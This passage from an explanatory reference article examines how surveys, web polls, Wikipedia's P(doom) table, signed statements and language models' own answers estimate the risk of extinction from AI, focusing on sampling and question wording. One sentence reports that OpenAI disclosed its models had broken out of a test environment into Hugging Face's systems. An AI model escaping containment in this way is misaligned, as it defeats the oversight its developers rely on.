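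The number of risks counted as "catastrophic" also depends on the probability threshold. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the Delphi study, call their 10% threshold a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. When the experts assumed people would take practical precautions, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

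## Polls of enthusiasts, event audiences and the AI safety community

The audience at the Harvard event of March 2026 gave an extinction-level outcome a mean probability of 50.5%, compared with the AI researchers' 16.2% in 2023. Polls of people already interested in the subject can't represent expert or public opinion, but they can show how much members of a community disagree and how the same people's answers change over an evening.

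### The Harvard audience

About 180 people came to the event, a book talk on 11 March. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

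The organisers advertised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. Before the talk, 129 people completed an anonymous questionnaire, and 113 did so afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match both questionnaires for 89 people. About half of the 89 worked outside academia, 13 were retired and eight were academics or researchers at a university. Ten rated their knowledge of the arguments as "expert level".

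The main question repeated AI Impacts' general question about an extinction-level outcome, with two changes. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. To calculate a mean, they counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median answer before the talk was 40–60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

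### Why the audience's answers were so high

Kestin and Soares list five likely reasons for the gap. Their study can't distinguish between these reasons because everyone in the room received the same questionnaire on the same evening. Testing each reason would require a separate comparison.

| Possible reason | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| People chose to attend | Survey a random sample from the same mailing lists |
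| The audience and AI researchers are different populations | Put the Harvard question to AI researchers |
| The word "unimpeded" | Leave the clause out for a random half of the audience |
| Ranges instead of numbers | Let a random half write a number |
| More than two years between the surveys | Repeat the original question with researchers in 2026 |

The added clause could change people's answers a good deal. Suppose a woman in the audience thinks there is an even chance that governments will rein in the AI companies, and puts the risk at 10% if they do and 50% if they don't. She would answer 30% to AI Impacts and 50% at Harvard.

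The arithmetic of the ranges matters less. If the ten invented researchers from the start of this reference had chosen from these ranges, their mean would have risen from 17.3% to between 18% and 21.5%, depending on which ranges the people at exactly 20% and 80% chose, and their median would have risen from 5% to 12.5%. The change in the median is large, but the mean rises by at most 4.2 points, and the gap between the two real means is 34 points. The ranges may also have influenced people in a way this calculation misses, since the middle option, the natural choice for someone with no idea, was "roughly a coin flip".

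The passage of time probably explains little of the gap, unless researchers became much more worried after the end of 2024, when their mean was only about two points higher.

Another question on the form gives a better idea of how unusual the audience was. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the statement that many AI leaders signed in 2023. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% in a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. All three groups read the same sentence, so the "unimpeded" clause and the seven ranges can't explain these differences, which leaves who answered and when. Being at Harvard doesn't seem to make people alarmed about AI, though the audience was mostly much older than the students and only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

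### What changed during the evening

After the event, the mean was 56.9%, up 6.4 points, and the median had moved up one range, to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares's abstract uses the midpoints of the ranges and gives the median as 50% before and 70% after, which makes the shift look about three times as large as the rise in the mean. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one.

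The size of the shift depended on how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.)

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
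| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers changed theirs by about 12 points in an hour, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, who already knew the debate, had barely changed theirs in eight weeks. Both results fit the idea that the arguments have most effect on people who are new to them. The fall among the experts comes from only two people, which is too few to interpret.

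Because the study compares each person's answers before and after, the rise among the 89 cannot be due to a change in who responded, as it might be in the AI Impacts surveys. But the 40 people who answered only beforehand may have been less impressed, and some may have left early. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise among all 129 would have been about 4.4 points.

It is also unclear why people changed their estimates. Kestin and Soares call the changes "belief updating" and note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. They concede that people who have just heard an argument that AI is dangerous may feel pressure to report more danger, even anonymously. Surveying a second audience after a talk by an equally able speaker with the opposite view would have helped to separate the effect of these arguments from the effect of any good talk. Asking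 the same 89 people again a month later would have shown whether the changes lasted.

### Two surveys of people who work on AI risk

Poll results depend on which people a pollster reaches, even among those who study AI risk for a living. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people researching long-term AI risks. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, or had recently left OpenAI. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies.

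Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". When the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, the mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. When the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%. Neither question mentioned extinction, and a future in which people live well but lose most of what they could have achieved would also count. One respondent complained of having to "split the difference" between such a future and the destruction of the world.

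Answers varied widely. One person answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI, as Bensinger did, had a mean of 80% on the second question, compared with 28% for the 22 who named another organisation. Without those five, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes a survey of much the same community in August 2020. The survey was sent to 135 researchers at a dozen organisations and to some independent researchers, and 75 replied. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% and the median was 10%. The question also covered deliberate misuse and wars made worse by AI, so it should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's second question, but its mean was little more than half of Bensinger's.

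Part of the explanation is again who replied. Only one of the 43 people who told Clarke and colleagues where they worked was at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger also mentions that respondents may have been influenced by knowing that he considers the risk high. The answer format differed too. In the comments on his results, Bensinger points out that Clarke and colleagues offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led people to think low answers were normal. The middle option on that list was 20%, while in the Harvard survey it was 40–60%.

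These surveys are more useful for studying disagreement inside the field than for estimating the risk. Clarke and colleagues asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had happened. They offered five scenarios, including a takeover by a single hostile system, a war between humans and deliberate misuse. The median probabilities were all between 10 and 12.5%, but individual answers varied widely. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one person, and most people thought several of the scenarios unlikely. A funder who supported work on only one scenario would therefore neglect what many specialists fear most.

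Such a survey can also correct an insider's picture of the community. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a disaster caused by unsolved technical problems. In his survey four years later, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did. Views may have shifted in that time and 19 people is a very small sample, but he concluded that he should have hedged more. He also noticed that people with high estimates tended to leave more substantial comments, so anyone who read only the comments would have thought the group more pessimistic than it was.

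### The 2026 summit and its two filters

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%.

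The question does not mention AI, so the 25% is not the group's estimate of the danger from AI. One respondent attributed most of the probability to events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others did not think disempowerment was necessarily bad. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would lose power permanently, perhaps in a future that still had value.

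The organisers chose whom to invite, and the respondents then chose whether to let others see their answers, so the published figures reflect two stages of selection from the field. A hypothetical field of 1,000 people, half worried and half calm, shows how the two stages combine. For simplicity, everyone invited attends and answers.

| Stage | Worried | Calm | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the field | 500 | 500 | 50% |
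| Invited to the summit | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Published, if 60% of the worried and 40% of the calm consent | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Published, if 40% of the worried and 80% of the calm consent | 40 | 40 | 50% |

The second filter can therefore add to the effect of the first or cancel it. In the last row, the published share matches the share in the whole field by luck, which nobody could tell from the 80 published answers.

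The invitations probably raised the real figures, because people who think the danger is small rarely choose careers in preventing it. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had recommended essays by leading proponents of those ideas before polling the attendees. The organisers accepted the point about selection but thought many attendees had formed their views, and probably answered the poll, before reading the essays.

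The effect of consent is harder to guess. One suggestion in the discussion of Bensinger's survey was that pessimists keep quiet in public because a low but worrying estimate makes a person sound like "a sober, skeptical scientist", while a high one makes them sound like a crank. That motive would be weaker here because the organisers quoted respondents anonymously. Readers would need the average of the withheld answers to judge this second filter.

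The summit survey is more informative about disagreements over priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to direct more resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power. The group leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, but respondents who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more spending on it, while those who expected AGI later tended to want less. A single average for "the AI safety community" would hide this split, which affects how the community spends its money.

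### Open web polls and audience votes

In August 2017 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, put a questionnaire online, open to anyone, to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. It asked when AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks, whether that would be good, and whether respondents wanted superintelligence to exist. Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 people. The Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) says the survey "drew over 50,000 people", but that figure appears among the website's traffic statistics and may include visitors who never answered.

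Anyone could take part in Tegmark's survey, whereas Müller and Bostrom had given each invited expert a unique link. A random sample of 14,866 people would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but that figure accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so it does not apply to Tegmark's respondents.

Suppose 40% of adults want superintelligence, and a futurist magazine circulates a poll about it. Of every 1,000 adults it could reach, 400 want superintelligence and 600 don't. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second respond, the poll records 120 votes in favour and 60 against, or 67% in favour. With a hundred times as many people, the result is still 67%, but the apparent margin of error shrinks from about seven points to less than one, so the bigger poll makes the wrong answer look more certain. If a group campaigning against AI circulates the same link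 and the response rates are reversed, the result is 18%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Some organisers build this effect into the design. *Anticipating AI-30*, a survey by the futurist group Transpolitica, encourages participants to post their answers on their own blogs with a link back to the questionnaire. New respondents are then likely to resemble the people whose blogs they read.

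The text around a poll can also affect the votes. Live Science's *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* mentioned countless possible benefits, then asked, just before the voting buttons, whether to stop AI before it could "potentially snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reported that 46% of the 1,787 readers who had responded wanted to stop AI development immediately.

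In 2025 the Future of Life Institute commissioned or ran a national survey of 2,000 US adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny. Still, if the pollsters drew or weighted the sample to match the population, these 2,000 answers are better evidence of American opinion than the 14,866 responses on the institute's own website.

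Lecture audiences are smaller but no less self-selected. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher then at Xiamen University, predicted that humanity would fight a war over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. He usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build them even though they might choose to wipe it out. He reports in *The Artilect War* that the votes usually split about 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. He gives no head counts, dates or places, so nobody can check whether he remembered the close votes better than the lopsided ones.

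He took the even splits as a sign that the coming conflict would be especially bitter. Yet he also noticed that most people in his audiences were, like him, "highly ambivalent". Undecided people who have to answer yes or no could easily split as evenly as two hostile camps. The votes also don't show what people believed before they heard him, because he asked only at the end. If he had also asked at the beginning and let people say how sure they were, he could have told a divided audience from a hesitant one and seen how much of the division came from his talk.

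## Lists of named people and signed statements

In November 2026 a table on Wikipedia listed the P(doom) of 39 people, from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to at least 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Instead of using a questionnaire, volunteers had gathered the figures from podcasts, news articles and social media posts, in which people were answering different questions. Signed statements avoid this problem because everyone signs the same text, but their organisers count only the people who agree.

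### The P(doom) table

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the article has no stated rule for who belongs in the table. In practice, editors add people who have said something in public that can be expressed as a number. The table includes AI researchers, company heads, two technology journalists, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission and the live streamer Destiny. Four rows rely on interviews by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*.

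All the figures are in one column, as if they were answers to the same question, but the original remarks behind five of them differ considerably.

| Person | Entry and date in the table | Original remark |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 50%, May 2023 | About 50% that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI; only about 20% that AI kills most or all people |
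| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | About 5–50%, May 2025 | Maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and nobody has a good estimate (written in May 2011) |
| Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy | 10–90%, August 2022 | Little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, if companies develop transformative AI very soon |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Under 0.01%, April 2024 | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
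| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | More than 0%, February 2024 | Worth researching really carefully |

The table dates Legg's estimate to the day in 2025 when an editor looked up the interview, but he gave it in 2011, in a written interview on the forum LessWrong. A reader could easily think he had already seen ChatGPT, which was released more than 11 years after he made the estimate.

Karnofsky's 10–90% is the range of opinions he thought defensible about one imagined scenario, not his own estimate. An editor turned a comparison LeCun made into a number. The entry for Hassabis, "more than 0%", gives almost no information because it fits everyone who does not rule out a catastrophe. Sam Altman has the same entry because he called the risk "big enough to take seriously". Sorting the table by size would put both men near LeCun, who thinks the danger is negligible.

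Editors have put some of the missing details in footnotes, which are lost when a journalist copies only the numbers. According to one footnote, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if somebody creates superintelligence. Other conditions are missing altogether. Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), a Greek report on interviews by Business Insider, gives Yampolskiy's 99.9% as the chance of extinction within a century unless AI development radically changes course. It also reports that David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, puts the chance of extinction at over 50%, possibly within five years. The table lists him at 75%, with no date or deadline.

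One person can give very different estimates on the same occasion. Geoffrey Hinton has two entries from one event in June 2024, which put the chance of disaster at 10–20% with everything considered and at more than 50% as his independent impression. If a compiler keeps only one of them, that choice determines whether Hinton is listed as expecting disaster.

The 37 usable rows have a median of 20% and a mean of 36%, using the midpoint of each range, the stated limit for entries such as ">80%", and Hinton's lower entry. The median is twice the 10% that AI Impacts found among researchers in December 2024. But these 37 people are not a sample of any group, and the calculation combines estimates of takeover, extinction and a spoiled future as if they were the same event.

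### Who gets a row and who does not

Thirteen of the 39 people in the table, or a third, have entries of 50% or higher. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only a quarter of the researchers answered 25% or more. High numbers are overrepresented in the table partly because people who consider AI extremely dangerous often work on the problem full time, speak about it in public and have a figure ready for interviewers.

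Journalists also prefer striking numbers. Business Insider asked six AI safety experts whether they were still saving for retirement. One of them, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% over the coming decades and was saving more than before because he feared AI would take his job. When the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported on the interviews, its headline, *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, was instead about Nate Soares. He puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 50% and has paid nothing into his pension for a decade.

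Very low estimates can be just as quotable. The software engineer Grady Booch compared his P(doom) to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. A researcher who gives a tentative answer, such as "perhaps 3%, but I haven't thought about it much", is unlikely to appear on a podcast or in the table.

People who answer in words rather than percentages are usually left out. In Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, calls the threat to humanity low but impossible to exclude. That is a clear and fairly common kind of answer, but an editor would have to invent a percentage for it. The same problem arises when people already in the table update their views in words. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Christiano said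 in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He may well have become more worried, but his row still had the 50% from 2023.

### Earlier lists and scorecards

Scott Alexander's 2015 blog post "AI Researchers on AI Risk" had a more modest purpose than the Wikipedia table. Critics had claimed that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared AI but that the people who worked on it knew better. Alexander replied by quoting worried researchers, including Stuart Russell and Legg. He chose them himself, but a few names are enough to refute the claim that no real expert is concerned. He also quoted sceptics and noticed a broad agreement that sorting the researchers into camps would have hidden: both sides wanted much the same thing, some capable people working on the problem and no panic or ban.

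In 2023 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reduced the views of prominent AI figures to a scorecard of yes-or-no answers. It covered whether AGI was likely to cause a disaster for civilisation if people did nothing. Someone who is confident that people will act can answer yes and still be hopeful. A yes can also mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty, and someone who sees a 20% chance of disaster has to answer no.

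*Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) collected yes-or-no answers from five experts. A New Zealand financial site republished the article as *Two out of five experts say artificial intelligence will kill us all*. The new headline turned two yes answers into a prediction the experts had not been asked for, since an expert can consider something a risk without expecting it to happen. In his own answer, *The real risk isn't AI becoming too smart*, Snoswell said no based on "the way technology currently stands" and worried instead about people's poor choices in building and deploying AI. An expert thinking about the systems of 2050 could answer yes without disagreeing with him about those of 2025.

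### What a signature commits people to

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is the sentence on extinction that many AI leaders signed. Krueger suggested keeping it short so that people with different views could accept it. By signing, they called the risk a global priority but did not commit to a probability, a law or a pause. Several signers later gave probability estimates that appear in the Wikipedia table, including 10% from the podcaster Lex Fridman, 12% from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and more than 90% from Max Tegmark.

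The organisers said they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and the announcement *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* expressed the hope of making the subject more acceptable in public debate. Organisers with these aims look for supporters and have no reason to count refusals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the statement's organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact, so the names are genuine.

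The announcement also says that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, "but notably not Meta". LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was a well-known sceptic, so his absence is easy to explain, but it doesn't show what his colleagues thought. Critics suspected that some company leaders had signed for publicity or to influence regulation, which would make even a genuine signature a poor guide to how worried the signer was.

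In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Signers endorsed that policy, but not any particular estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could sign because even that seems too high for a project most people have not agreed to. Someone who puts it at 40% could refuse because a ban seems impossible to enforce, or because only the most careful developers seem likely to obey it.

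The institute opened this statement to the public, and it drew more than 100,000 signatures. That total mostly measures the campaign's reach. Learning about experts' views requires picking out their names, and even then many people were missing for unknown reasons. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had both signed the 2023 sentence but did not sign this one. The simpler explanation is that they were willing to call the risk a priority but not to ban what their companies were trying to build. Comparing the two lists is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether they had become less worried.

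### Pacing the Frontier

Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao also signed. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems build their successors.

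The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. It is therefore wrong to count them with the researchers who favoured slowing or stopping in the Cybernews poll, because someone can want that option and still be content with the current pace.

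The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan reported more than 1,200 the next day, Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* more than 1,290, and the programmer Simon Willison 1,324. The count later reached 1,386, 22% more than at launch.

This growth need not mean that anyone changed their mind. Suppose 2,000 employees agree with the text from the start, but only 1,134 hear of it and sign before publication. If another 252 then learn of it from colleagues or the news and sign, the total rises to 1,386. The total would also hardly fall if support declined, because signatories who lost interest would have to ask the organisers to remove their names. Timing probably also helped the statement gain signatures. It came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its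 models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, so many employees were presumably already uneasy when they saw the text.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on launch day, contains 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter chose anonymity, and similar caution may have kept others from signing at all. Some people may also have felt pressure to sign, since some signers were following their own chief executive or chief scientist. OpenAI publicly agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, so its employees were not defying their employer by signing.

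Mowshowitz thinks the statement should ideally be uncontroversial. If he is right, it is harder to explain why some employees did not sign than why others did. Some may have found the text too weak, others may have feared that tools for slowing down would soon be used, and many may never have read it. Nobody has a count of the employees who received the text, so the share who signed is unknown.

Those who stay off a list occasionally explain why. Earlier in July, Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in favour of open AI models, and readers could have mistaken its absence for support for a ban. Willison notes that the company published its own position three days later. It said it had never advocated banning such models, but wanted action against companies that copy the abilities of other firms' systems on an industrial scale.

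### The declarations of September 2026

In September 2026, laboratory staff began to attract attention with warnings in their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, responded by estimating the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

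Half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 had already given an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. But Hubinger's claim is considerably stronger, because he meant the death of every person within ten years, while the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. A researcher could answer 10% in the survey and still put Hubinger's scenario at 1%.

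These declarations are useful evidence because the surveys reach few people at the leading companies. They show that at least one senior safety researcher at such a company considers extinction within a decade a real possibility and said so while still employed there. They can't show how many of his colleagues agree, because an employee who put the risk at 1% had little reason to announce it that week, and reporters had little reason to quote it.

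Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the claims themselves. Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?* reports her argument that a scientific claim must be open to proof or disproof. Her objection is valid for Hubinger's 10% estimate. Human survival to 2036 would not refute it, since it allowed a 90% chance of survival, and extinction would leave nobody to check it. Researchers can, however, test the same people's forecasts of earlier events, as the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to do. Without such a record, readers have little basis for rejecting the complaint in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that people who offer these numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

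### Svenska Dagbladet's 50 researchers

In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet put the same question to 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. It asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The three Chalmers mathematicians answered 60–80%, which is more extreme than the same figure in a row of the Wikipedia table with no time limit, because the poll's question had a deadline. Other respondents called the risk low or declined to estimate it.

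Omni's summary does not explain how the newspaper chose the 50. If reporters approached people known for their opinions on AI, people with extreme views are probably over-represented, as they are in Wikipedia's table. If they invited researchers from a staff list, the poll would be closer to a small survey. The three most pessimistic respondents, who make up only 6% of the sample, work in the same subject at the same university, so they may have influenced one another, or one may have suggested the others to a reporter.

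An average would give the three professors far more weight than that. Suppose they all answer 70%, another 27 people answer 2%, and the remaining 20 decline because they think an estimate is impossible. The mean of the 30 numbers is 8.8%, and the three professors account for four fifths of it. The median is 2%. Neither figure includes the 20 who declined, the second-largest group in this example. The newspaper's account of the real poll did include such people as a third group, but a table of percentages would leave them out.

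### The answers of 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question about an extinction-level outcome to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how long it works before answering. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' answers in 2023 had varied five times as much.

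Such close agreement would be more impressive among 241 people who had studied the question separately. Kauk thinks the models' answers are probably not independent judgments and likely reflect their training data, including published expert polls, and the developers' choices in aligning them. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The 10% also lies between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, about where a blend of the published figures would fall. Kauk warns that AI systems may thus give people a false impression of consensus.

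The format also removed some disagreement. The models had to return a number, so they could not decline to estimate, as the Nordic researchers did. They also had to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI.

Copying may not explain every pattern. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates. More capable models may assess AI's abilities more accurately, but they may instead have learned more from the same published estimates. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping such estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether its estimate is still 10%.
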